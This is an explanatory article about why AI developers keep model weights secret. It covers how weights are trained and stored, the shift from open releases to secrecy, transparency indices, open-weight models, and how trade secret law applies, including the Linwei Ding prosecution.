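# Model Weights as Trade Secrets: Insider-Threat Controls and Research Transparency

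## What model weights are and what it means to keep them secret

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. The weights and the model's architecture, the fixed plan for how those numbers combine, are together enough to run the model. Frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability, mostly keep the weights of their best models secret and guard them against both outsiders and their own staff. They rely on trade secret law, computer security, and employee screening and monitoring. The main objection is that secrecy also keeps the weights from scientists and officials who would like to test the companies' claims about their models.

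### From training to a file

A modern model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer before and passes one number on. It multiplies each input x by a weight w, adds up the products, adds one more learned number (a "bias") and puts the sum through a fixed function f, so its output is f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b). The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a weight as the strength of one connection. The term "the weights" usually covers the biases too.

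Before training, the weights are roughly random and the output is noise. Training repeats one loop an enormous number of times. The training program feeds the network a stretch of text, and the network gives a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). An error score, the loss L, is high when the token that came next got a low probability. The program uses calculus to find the direction in which a small change to each weight would lower the loss, then moves the weight a small step that way, replacing w with w − η·∂L/∂w, where η sets the size of the step. Nobody picks the individual values. Bengio and colleagues write that this first stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Later stages adjust the same numbers again so that the model follows instructions and refuses some requests. The trained refusals are therefore stored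 in the same file as the model's abilities, and whoever holds the file can try to train them away.

The size of that file is the number of weights multiplied by the bits each one takes. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. At 16 bits (two bytes) each, they would take 5.6 terabytes, and at 4 bits, 1.4 terabytes. The actual download is about 1.56 terabytes in 96 parts, according to the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿's *Kimi K3开源最大的好处，不是给你下载来用* (2026). The excess is probably from parts of the network that Moonshot left at higher precision, plus the scaling factors that 4-bit formats need. *K2-Horizon* (2026) lists 706 GiB, or about 758 billion bytes, for a smaller model with 375 billion weights at 16 bits, which is close to the calculated 750 billion bytes.

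A frontier model's weights take up on the order of a terabyte or more, but rounding them can shrink that with little loss in performance. In the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), going from an 8-bit to a mostly 4-bit version of one language model cut the memory needed to run it from 646 to 370 gigabytes and lowered its average score on eleven tests from 78.95 to 78.19. A terabyte is a lot of data to send out of a company's network unnoticed, but it fits on a portable drive the size of a phone.

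### Why a copy is enough

According to RAND (2024), an American non-profit research organisation, someone who steals a model's weights needs only computing power and the model's architecture to run it, and may be able to infer the architecture from the structure of the weights. The thief avoids the cost of training the model. RAND cites estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

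Open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, show what running a copy involves, since the person who downloads one is technically in the position of a successful thief. The page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, gives one command that installs the serving software and another that starts the model. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model of 816 billion parameters running on two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. (At 16 bits per weight the model would need 1.6 terabytes, so the desktop copy must be a rounded one.)

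Hardware is still an obstacle to using the largest models. Kimi K3 uses only 16 of its 896 "experts", or sub-networks, for each token, about 104 billion parameters, but all 2.8 trillion have to sit in fast memory in case the next token needs them. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerator chips. The columnist 快刀青衣 (2026), in *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账*, put their price at about 17 million yuan and their power draw at nearly 45 kilowatts. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) points out that releasing a component does not alone give people usable access to it. The hardware requirement rules out most hobbyists, but it does little to reassure a developer worried about a rival company or a foreign state.

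Anyone who holds a copy of a model's weights can use it without the developer's supervision. A company that runs a model on its own servers can log requests, block some of them, suspend accounts and withdraw the model. It can do none of this to a copy on someone else's machines, and it can't recall that copy. Bengio and colleagues point out that hosting sites can take a file down, but people who have already saved it can keep it and pass it on.

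### The other four assets

A developer may also keep secret the model's architecture, training data, source code and what people in the field call algorithmic insights. People who discuss "securing the model" tend to group these with the weights, although they differ in size, how many people need them and how easily they leak.

The weights are large, and hardly anyone needs the file itself. Staff use the model constantly, but most only need to send it inputs and read its outputs. A company can let them do this through an interface that doesn't allow them to copy the weights. Few losses have been recorded so far. RAND wrote in 2024 that at least one leading model, and possibly a second, had already leaked irretrievably, while Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. Both can be right, because weights can also leak from outsiders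 who received them from the developer.

The architecture, which includes the number of layers, their width and how they connect, is tiny by comparison. RAND notes that an engineer can memorize it and leave with it. Many more people also have to know it, including researchers looking for improvements and engineers trying to make the model run faster.

Training data may take up more room than the weights (RAND repeats a rumour of more than 10 terabytes for GPT-4), but much of it was never the developer's secret, because developers scrape it from public websites or buy it from commercial suppliers, and a competitor can do the same. The selection does belong to the company, including the filters, the proportions of the mixture, and the examples it paid people to write or label. That work takes a lot of labour, some of it under contract in other countries. Many people see pieces of the data but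 few see all of it, so pieces leak more easily than the whole.

Source code is the human-readable instructions for preparing the data, training the model and serving it. It is text, and much smaller than the weights. Engineers read and change it every day, so a company cannot put it behind a query-only interface as it can the weights, and an employee who can open the code can usually copy it.

Algorithmic insights are the techniques and design know-how used to build a model, held in code, in documents and in people's heads. They overlap with architecture and code, but they also include knowledge of why a design works and which alternatives failed. The *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* (2026), published under Moonshot's Kimi brand, lists the changes behind K3 in one paragraph: two revisions to how information flows through the network, a sparser use of experts, and better training and data recipes. It reports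 that together they made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as the previous generation. Taken at face value, that means reaching a given level of ability with two fifths of the computing power. The paragraph leaves out a great deal, and a competitor would still have to make the ideas work, but researchers who know the rest can take it to their next job without copying any files. RAND confined its study to the weights partly because it judged them easier to secure than architecture or training data, though it added that the other components need protection too.

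Developers publish some of these assets and hold back others. According to 凤凰网科技's *Kimi K3正式开源* (2026), Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 along with a technical report on the model's architecture and training methods and three pieces of Moonshot's infrastructure software. The article does not list training data among the released items. Meta released the weights of its Llama models with the code for running them but not the code for training them. Because of such partial releases, Bengio and colleagues prefer the term "open-weight" to "open source" for most such models.

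Any of the five can in principle be a trade secret, which is information that has economic value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable measures to keep secret. Insiders are the people best placed to take one. They have authorised access to a company's systems, premises or information, and include employees and contractors. Exfiltration is the unauthorised copying of data out of a protected system, by an insider or an intruder. This definition doesn't cover an engineer who remembers an architecture, although the company may have lost just as much.

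### What an outsider can see

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sets out six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. For secrecy, the main differences are between an unreleased model, a model behind an interface and an open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was all three within a few weeks. Until late October 2026, only Moonshot could use it. Kimi then offered it through its apps and an API, which lets other people's software send requests to the model, and promised the weights by 4 November (*Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, 2026). TechNode reported in *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) that the weights were on Hugging Face by 5 November.

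Outsiders know only what a company chooses to tell them about an unreleased model, and the company may not even disclose that the model exists. In 2025, the public learned that an experimental OpenAI system had solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level, but could not query the system.

Anyone with an account can query a model behind an interface. This is black-box access, in which the user sends inputs and reads outputs but cannot inspect or change what lies between them. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a model, that is, train it a little more on their own examples, without giving them the weights. Researchers call the general arrangement structured access, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists enforcing rules of use, monitoring, and revoking access as powers the developer keeps. However, someone who collects enough outputs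 can train another model on them, a technique called distillation, and so acquire some of the original's ability without any of its weights.

An open-weight model gives researchers white-box access, meaning they can inspect and change its internals. They can read any weight, record what each layer computes, retrain the model or remove parts of it. However, 快刀青衣 observes that the file contains layers of numerical matrices, which a person cannot follow line by line as they could source code. The file also omits the training data and the developer's reasons for its choices.

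The same distinction applies inside a company. An employee who can chat with an unreleased model has black-box access to it, but may have no more access to the weights than a customer does.

### Three meanings of transparency

People who demand more transparency from AI developers may be asking for any of three things, and an argument for one is often a poor argument for another.

A company can be open about a model in three ways. It can publish the model itself, usually the weights. It can publish information about the model: what data went into it, how the company tested it, what the tests found, how the company protects it and who decided to release it. Bengio and colleagues call this institutional transparency. It can also let a chosen examiner, such as a government institute or an auditor, inspect the model with access the public doesn't get, though the examiner may have to keep some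 of what they see confidential.

A developer can offer any of these without the others. Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open on 15 October 2026 with a shorter document of test results, and said the full evaluation report would follow. Kimi publicly described K3's architecture before releasing its weights. A company could also give one government laboratory access to everything and publish nothing.

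These forms of disclosure also differ in how much the public must take on trust. If the weights are published, any competent person with the hardware can repeat a test. If the company publishes a document, people can see what it says it did, but they have to believe it or find another way to check. If the company chooses an examiner, the public relies on that person's competence and independence, and on the company having shown the examiner the right model.

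Secrecy about weights directly rules out only the first of these, but it makes the other two matter more, which creates the conflict. By restricting copies, a developer protects an investment that may run to hundreds of millions of dollars. It may also protect the public, since a stolen model could reach people who would remove its safeguards, and nobody could take it back. How much this protects the public depends on what people can already download. Bengio and colleagues put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones, and in October 2026 Kimi reported that K3.1 Pro came within a point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on one test of coding agents. But restricting copies also keeps them from sceptical researchers, and it leaves the developer to decide who may check its claims.

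## How developers went from publishing models to guarding their weights

In 2018, laboratories often published a good language model's weights online with the paper, as Google did with BERT and OpenAI did with the first GPT. By March 2023, OpenAI would not disclose even the number of weights in GPT-4. It gave reasons for its disclosure decisions on each model in between, so its releases are a convenient way to follow the change.

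### GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 with a paper that described the architecture and how OpenAI had gathered the training text from about eight million web pages that Reddit users had linked to. It withheld the text itself, the training code and the full model, which had 1.5 billion weights. It released a version less than a tenth of that size, saying that people might use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others online or automate spam. OpenAI continued what it called a staged release with larger versions in May and August, looking for signs of misuse in between, and released the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far.

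OpenAI withheld the weights for nine months, but others released an equivalent model sooner. In August 2019, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, then at Brown University, collected similar text, followed the published description and trained a model of the same size. They put the computing cost at about $50,000. When the method is public and training is cheap, withholding the weights delays others for about as long as it takes to repeat the training.

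When OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020, it published more about the model than it now would about any flagship. The paper gave the number of weights (175 billion), the number and width of the layers, the computing power used in training, and the mix of training text by source, 60% of which was a filtered crawl of the web. OpenAI never released the weights. In June it opened an API instead, explaining that selling access would help pay for its research, that few organisations could run such a large model anyway, and that it could cut off harmful uses of an API but couldn't recall a released model. In September it licensed GPT-3 exclusively to Microsoft. OpenAI was now withholding weights for commercial as well as safety reasons, with no planned end date.

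OpenAI withheld much of the technical description of GPT-4 as well as its weights. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) identifies the model as a Transformer, the standard type of network for language, trained on public and licensed data and then adjusted with human feedback. It omits the model's size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge the week the report came out that competition was the more important reason for the time being. OpenAI also said it planned to share further technical details with some third parties, who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

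A graph in the GPT-4 Technical Report shows how a company can publish a result while withholding details behind it. OpenAI wanted to demonstrate that it could predict GPT-4's final loss, the error score from training, before training finished. It fitted a curve of the form L(C) = aCᵇ + c, where C is training compute, to models that used up to 10,000 times less compute than GPT-4, and the prediction was accurate. But OpenAI scaled the horizontal axis so that GPT-4's compute equals 1, which lets readers check that the method worked without learning how much compute any of the models used.

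Readers therefore had to guess how much text GPT-4 was trained on. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) estimated about 28 trillion tokens under the usual scaling rules, but only about 2 trillion if the model used a sparse mixture-of-experts design. OpenAI had not disclosed whether it did.

### Leaving something out and keeping it safe

Withholding a detail is a decision about what to publish. A company that leaves the size of its training set out of a report makes that decision once and can reverse it later. It still has to rely on its staff to be discreet, but its products work just as well if very few employees know the number.

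Developers have to guard weights that some staff and many machines use every day. To answer customers' queries, a company's servers must have the weights loaded in their chips' memory, often in several data centres. Engineers also compress the weights, retrain them and move them to new hardware. One of RAND's working assumptions is that commercial use requires the model to be online and highly available, which limits how far a company can isolate it.

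Facts about a model's training usually leak piecemeal, when staff talk at conferences or change jobs, and each piece is useful to a few specialists. A weights file, by contrast, has to be complete to be useful, but then anyone with the hardware can use it.

OpenAI could treat GPT-2's weights as something left out of a publication, because nobody was paying to use the model. From June 2020, it had to run GPT-3 for customers while keeping the model's weights from them, so withholding weights became a job for a security team.

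### RAND's argument for putting the weights first

RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies, and in 2024 gave two reasons for concentrating on weights.

One reason to guard weights is that a thief who steals them doesn't need the computing power (thousands of chip-years for GPT-4), data and algorithmic improvements that make a frontier model hard to build. The thief pays only to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, the estimated cost of training GPT-4 would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output.

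Weights are also easier for a company to protect than an architecture that many engineers know by heart or data that was already partly public.

This is a good argument about where a security team should spend its effort first, but it gives much less support to secrecy in general, which people sometimes use it to defend. If architecture leaks easily, a company that refuses to publish it gains some delay, which it has to weigh against the certain loss to everyone outside. If rivals can collect most of the same data, they learn little from a list of sources, although they may learn a lot from the filters and proportions. A company that has secured its weights can describe the model more fully, because a description alone doesn't let anyone run it.

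The GPT-2 case suggests otherwise, since the published description did lead to a working copy, for $50,000. Whether a description would do so today depends on who reads it. A fraudster or a small extremist group can't spend tens of millions of dollars on training, so a published architecture is almost useless to them, while a stolen weights file gives them the model. A rival laboratory or a state with its own data centres already has the chips and the training text but may lack the techniques, so a detailed technical report could be more useful to it than last year's weights. RAND's ranking therefore fits the first kind of adversary better than the second. RAND has since written separately about algorithmic insights.

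RAND's argument for protecting weights excludes models whose weights are not critical to secure. RAND also noted that there is no point in guarding particular copies of a model once its developer has published it. It wanted the decision to publish to depend on whether the model's risks justify controlling access, which requires a judgement about each model and gives no general reason to keep weights secret.

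### Who gives which reason

Developers mostly give commercial reasons for withholding information. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores companies on what they disclose. Its entry for Anthropic repeats the same sentence for 27 of the 100 items, stating that the information is proprietary and that Anthropic withholds it to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property. Google declined to disclose 30 items and gave more specific reasons, citing trade secrets and reverse engineering for architecture and compute. It argued that a figure for total compute, combined with the number of parameters and a summary of the data, could let competitors work out its approach and help "bad actors triangulate even more specifics". This is a plausible reason to withhold the combination, but a weaker one for withholding the compute figure alone, from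 which a competitor could roughly estimate Google's spending but learn little about its methods.

The national-security case for guarding weights comes from RAND and from parts of government. RAND argues that future models may be dangerous enough to give the public its own interest in their security, beyond the owner's, and that companies should therefore prepare for top-priority operations by foreign states. For the same reason, RAND wanted policymakers to be better informed and able to engage with developers on how they manage risk. It objected to leaving security plans entirely to internal teams, because one team's idiosyncratic view could have consequences far beyond the company. National security is a reason to protect weights from theft, but it is hard to use it to justify withholding information from regulators.

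Sometimes the commercial and safety motives are impossible to separate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had unusual access, and Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public. METR published its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding confidential details that might speed up its competitors, a reason a company could give whether it was worried about an AI race or wanted to win one.

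Disclosing training data also carries a legal risk unrelated to theft, because copyright holders are suing developers and could use any list of sources as evidence. The GPT-3 paper named two of its sources only as "Books1" and "Books2". In 2023 authors who sued OpenAI used those labels, and the quantities printed beside them, to argue that the books must have come from pirate libraries. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case brought by authors. Wan and colleagues conclude that such lawsuits discourage companies from being open about data. Google's stated reason for withholding its sources was that someone who knew them could plant harmful material in them, an attack called data poisoning. Both concerns may be real, but a company has an obvious incentive to mention only data poisoning. European law now requires developers to publish a summary of their training data,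 whatever their reasons for secrecy.

### What the Foundation Model Transparency Index measured

Researchers at Stanford and other universities have tried since 2023 to measure how much developers disclose about their models. Their Foundation Model Transparency Index is a list of 100 yes-or-no items. About a third concern what went into a model (data, labour, compute, methods), about a third concern the model itself and its testing, and the rest concern its distribution and use. Two researchers score each company separately on every item and settle their disagreements, and the company can then contest the result. A company gets one point for each item on which it has disclosed enough, and its score is the total.

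| Edition | Companies | Who gathered the information | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | The researchers | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | The companies | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | 7 companies; the researchers for the other 6 | 41 | 95 |

The rise and later sharp fall in average scores reflect changes in how the reports were produced and scored, as well as changes in openness. In 2024 the researchers asked companies to write their own reports, and the companies used them to disclose new information on an average of 16.6 items each. In 2025 the researchers rewrote the list of items to make it stricter, adding 55 and carrying over only 9 unchanged. Wan and colleagues approached 23 companies that year, and 7 agreed to submit reports, half as many as the year before. Reports that companies wrote themselves scored about twice as high as those the researchers compiled. The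 stricter list and lower participation explain some of the fall from 58 to 41.

The comparison is a little more informative when limited to the nine companies that Wan and colleagues scored in both 2024 and 2025. Seven of them scored lower in 2025, including Meta, which fell from 60 to 31, Mistral, from 55 to 18, and OpenAI, from 49 to 35. Writer and IBM scored higher, with IBM rising from 64 to 95, even though they were scored on the same stricter list.

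The best evidence of a real decline is the particular things that companies used to disclose and then stopped disclosing:

- AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data in 2024 (1.2 trillion tokens), along with its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions. In 2025 it gave none of these.
- OpenAI had named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider, and no longer did. It also published far less about how it enforces its usage rules.
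- Meta had reported using 16,000 chips of a named type. For Llama 4 it named the type and the total chip-hours but not the number of chips, and it released no technical report.
- Mistral's flagship had been an open-weight model. Its 2025 flagship was closed.

These examples show that the change in the list doesn't explain everything, but they were hand-picked, so they can't show how common such reversals were.

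Companies have been consistently secretive about what goes into their models. The first edition of *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) scored ten developers on transparency. They averaged 20% on data and 17% on compute, but 62% on describing what their models could do. In the 2025 edition, thirteen developers averaged 15% on the properties of their training data, and six of them, including OpenAI and Google, scored zero on basic information about the model itself. No company reported how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to advertise the model's abilities.

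Wan and colleagues attribute much of this to choice, because IBM earned all 34 points for inputs while Midjourney and Mistral earned none. IBM's score shows that disclosure is possible, but it is weaker evidence about frontier developers, since IBM said its model cost about $10 million in total. Writer, the only other company to disclose all the compute items, put its model's cost at $7 million to $8 million. Companies whose models are inexpensive to build and whose business customers want reassurance have little to lose by being open. Wan and colleagues also observe that developers disclose the least about compute for the models thought to have used the most.

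One item covers whether a company describes its measures against theft of the weights. Eight of the thirteen companies did so in enough detail to earn the point, including Anthropic and Google, which had both cited security as a reason for withholding other information. Apparently, a company can describe some of its protections without helping thieves.

### How much compute outsiders thought Claude used

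This silence had distorted public knowledge of training compute. On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used under 10²⁶ operations in training, and that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

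Outsiders had been estimating because they had little other information, and companies occasionally corrected them. In March 2025, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) posted a note in which a writer reported that Anthropic had contacted them after publication to say that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. The public learned that figure because Anthropic chose to correct a published error.

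Errors of this kind distort other estimates. Researchers often treat a model's ability as depending on "effective compute", E = A × C, where C is the computing power used in training and A is how efficiently the developer's methods turn it into ability. Outsiders can learn something about E by testing the model, but they have to guess C. If their guess is five times too high, their estimate of A will be five times too low. People who overestimated Anthropic's compute would have attributed its lead to buying chips, when more of it came from better methods. Kaplan says that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains, although he still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

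Policy depends on the figure too. A US export-control framework of January 2025, since withdrawn, set requirements for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and several proposals for international agreements rely on monitoring the data centres big enough to train dangerous models. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong post published the day after Kaplan's article, raised a concern about one such proposal, which assumed that developers could safely publish their algorithmic progress because inspectors would be monitoring every cluster able to exploit it. If frontier models need less compute than people thought, smaller, unmonitored clusters may soon be enough.

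Anthropic's correction gave the direction of the public's error but not its size for any model, so outsiders still had to guess. Kaplan wrote of "most" models, and someone replying to backslashN immediately tried to work out which, suggesting that the larger Mythos and Fable models had probably exceeded the line and that some versions of Opus had not.

The disclosure also weakens RAND's ranking somewhat. In 2024, weights were worth stealing in large part because the computing behind them cost so much. If that cost is lower than outsiders believed and technique accounts for more of the lead, a developer's methods are a bigger share of what it has to protect. That gives frontier companies a better reason to keep quiet about technique than they had two years ago, but not about how much compute they used.

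AI companies have begun to disclose some of this information, on their own terms. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published his company's loss figures going back to GPT-3.5 as a possible basis for agreed limits on development. A month later Kaplan, who concedes that laboratories "rarely share this kind of data", responded with Anthropic's. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic also gave figures for how it divides its compute, how much of its research AI performs and how well it oversees its AI agents. The two rivals published kinds of data they had long kept private once they wanted a coordinated slowdown, which the data would help bring about.

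### Developers that still release weights

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made the best-known case for releasing weights in an open letter of July 2024. His argument was partly commercial. Meta earns its money from advertising and doesn't depend on selling access to models, so giving one away costs it little, and if other companies build on Meta's models, Meta doesn't have to rely on a competitor's. Customers can run an open-weight model on their own machines, adapt it to their own data and keep using it whatever the developer later decides. He also argued that a model becomes safer when more people examine it.

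He then directly attacked the case for guarding weights. America's adversaries are good at espionage, he wrote, a model fits on a thumb drive, and most technology companies are nowhere near secure enough to stop them. Keeping models closed would therefore deny the weights to universities and small firms, while the states that everyone worried about got them anyway. This is a serious argument as long as security is poor, and Meta's own LLaMA had leaked in 2023. But RAND drew the opposite conclusion from much the same facts: companies should start investing in security at once. He also left out everyone between universities and foreign intelligence services, such as criminal groups that could never break into a data centre but can download a file.

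Zuckerberg later hedged, writing in July 2025 that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to release. Meta still published the weights of Muse Spark Open in October 2026. A company that is open because models are not its product may reconsider if that changes.

Releasing weights doesn't guarantee openness about anything else, either. In the 2025 Index, the five companies with open-weight flagships averaged about 50 points and the eight with closed ones about 35. Without IBM, the open-weight average drops to about 39. Wan and colleagues found that IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, the most influential open-weight developers, averaged 30. Writer, whose flagship is closed, scored 72. Of the five open-weight companies, only IBM released the code needed to train its model as well as to run it.

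Open-weight developers also need to protect their weights, but only until they release them. Moonshot AI first kept Kimi K3.1 Pro to itself, then sold access to it before making the weights available for download in November. The weights would have been worth stealing in the weeks before the release, but Moonshot no longer had to guard them afterward.

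## How trade secret law applies to model weights

Moonshot could probably have claimed the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro as a trade secret until it published them. No American court appears to have ruled on whether a frontier model's weights qualify, but the legal definition fits them well, better than it fits most other things a developer keeps secret. The law protects developers much less against a competitor who never accesses the weights.

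### The three conditions

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets the owner of a trade secret sue in federal court. Its definition of a trade secret, which also applies in the criminal law on trade secret theft, is in section 1839 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code (2021). The definition covers "all forms and types" of business, scientific, technical and engineering information, however stored, and mentions formulas, compilations, programs and codes. Model weights are plainly technical information, but they are trade secrets only if they meet three further conditions. The Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in California and other western states, lists these as secrecy, reasonable measures to maintain that secrecy, and economic value.

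Information is secret if people who could profit from it don't generally know it and can't readily work it out by proper means. Model weights easily meet this condition. Two training runs that follow the same recipe from different random starting values produce different weights, so even someone who knows the whole recipe can't derive a developer's weights from it.

A company can share a trade secret without losing legal protection, as long as the recipient owes it a duty of confidence. A developer can therefore load its weights onto a cloud provider's machines or give an auditor access to them. Giving outside scientists access under a confidentiality agreement doesn't forfeit protection either, though a company may have other good reasons to refuse them.

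Publication ends trade secret protection only for what the company published. A developer that describes its architecture in a paper can still claim the weights as a trade secret. If a company fine-tunes published weights W into W′, it can claim only the change, W′ − W, and whatever it did to produce that change, because W is already public.

If a thief posts the weights online and thousands of people download them, the developer can still sue the thief but probably can't stop the downloaders. A California appeals court reached that result in 2004 over a program that defeated DVD copy protection, because the code had already spread across the internet.

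The weights' economic value has to come from their secrecy, which is a narrower test than whether the model is valuable. A developer can point to the training costs a thief would avoid. Potential value also counts, so the definition covers unreleased models. But weights can lose this value as open-weight models improve. The best of these are less than a year behind the best closed models, so a two-year-old checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) may be worse than a model anyone can download for free. Its owner would then have to argue that the checkpoint still reveals something about the company's methods.

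Individual facts about a model can also fail this test. Google cited trade secrets when it declined to give the Foundation Model Transparency Index its compute figures. In court, Google would have to explain what a competitor would gain from knowing them.

Finally, the owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret. The measures don't have to be the best available or to have worked. In the classic case, *du Pont v. Christopher* (1970), photographers flew over a half-built chemical plant that would have revealed DuPont's secret process. The court held that DuPont did not have to put a roof over the construction site at enormous expense.

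### Security records as evidence

Much of what a security team does to prevent theft also helps the company's lawyers if the weights are stolen. A confidentiality agreement creates a duty of secrecy, and breaching that duty is one of the "improper means" of getting a secret under the Act, though the agreement can't override the Act's immunity for whistleblowers. Training records show that an employee knew the rules. A short list of people with access to the weights shows that the company treated them differently from ordinary files. Access logs show who opened the weights and when.

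xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had to make this kind of argument when it accused OpenAI of taking its secrets. Beck Reed Riden's *xAI Files Amended Complaint Against OpenAI*, an analysis from an American law firm, notes that xAI added new allegations about how it had protected the information.

Security rules can also hurt the company in court. If it writes strict rules but lets engineers ignore them, the defence will point this out. It will also struggle to show that it singled out the important documents if it marks every one "confidential".

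Trade secret law requires only reasonable precautions, far less than security researchers call for. A developer that restricts access, keeps logs and has staff sign confidentiality agreements may well satisfy a court and still have no real chance of stopping a foreign intelligence service. RAND's case for much stronger protection therefore can't rest on trade secret law. A court order would also be little use against a foreign agency that already has a copy of the weights.

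### Europe, copyright and patents

The European Union's Trade Secrets Directive, also from 2016, has nearly the same three conditions, so weights should qualify there too. It covers civil claims and leaves criminal penalties to the member states. It also lets courts act against "infringing goods", meaning those that benefit significantly from an unlawfully acquired secret. This might cover a model trained with a stolen recipe, if a court counted a model as goods. Like American law, the Directive permits independent discovery and reverse engineering, though a contract can sometimes restrict reverse engineering.

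Copyright is an alternative to trade secret law for protecting software, but it may not cover model weights. American copyright requires a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in 2025, and a training program sets the individual weights. A developer could answer that its engineers chose the data, the architecture and the training goals, much as a photographer chooses the scene and the settings. But they made those choices to improve performance, and copyright protects expression rather than functional methods. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) concludes that weights are largely not copyrightable.

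Europe's separate database right doesn't fit model weights well either. It protects investment in collecting existing data, and the EU's Court of Justice held in 2004 that money spent on creating new data doesn't count.

Patents protect inventions, so they don't cover model weights, which are lists of numbers. A developer could try to patent a training method, but in *Recentive v. Fox* (2025) the American appeals court for patents rejected claims that merely applied ordinary machine learning to a new kind of data. A successful applicant would also have to publish the method in enough detail for others to repeat it, and then detect infringement inside a competitor's data centre. Patent offices usually take years to grant a patent, by which time the model would probably be obsolete. Developers therefore mostly depend on trade secret law and contracts to protect weights.

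### An employee copies a checkpoint

Suppose a developer sells access to a model through an interface, keeps the weights on its own servers and makes every employee sign a confidentiality agreement. A departing engineer then copies a checkpoint to a personal drive.

The developer's claim is strongest when an engineer takes the weights file, because the file is secret and valuable and taking it breaches a duty. The company doesn't need to show that anyone ran the model, since the Act covers acquiring a secret by improper means as well as using or disclosing it. The copying is also unusually easy to prove. If investigators find the file, a cryptographic fingerprint will show whether it matches the original, and even a lightly fine-tuned copy would have weights suspiciously close to the original's. The engineer's best defence would be that the company let people copy checkpoints freely.

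*United States v. Linwei Ding* is the closest case, although the charges did not concern weights. Ding was a Google software engineer. According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), prosecutors said the stolen information described the hardware and software platform that lets Google's data centres train large models. It included chip blueprints meant in part to reduce Google's reliance on Nvidia. The government said Ding pasted material into a note-taking program on a company laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Google's network records provided good evidence of the theft, but Google found the main uploads in them only around the end of 2023, more than a year after the uploads began.

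Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) reported that Ding's lawyers told the jury the documents were not trade secrets and the case turned Google's rules for employees into criminal law. At the close of the trial, they added that Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents. In January 2026, the jury convicted him on seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

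On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria overturned half of that verdict, acquitting Ding of the seven economic espionage counts but letting the seven theft convictions stand. Economic espionage requires proof that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or its agents. Chhabria noted in his order, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), that nothing at trial tied Ding's colleagues in China to the government.

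Ding's sentence was light, given that each theft count carried up to ten years. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release, a $2,500 fine and nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reported in October that Ding was appealing. That month, the US imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to the case.

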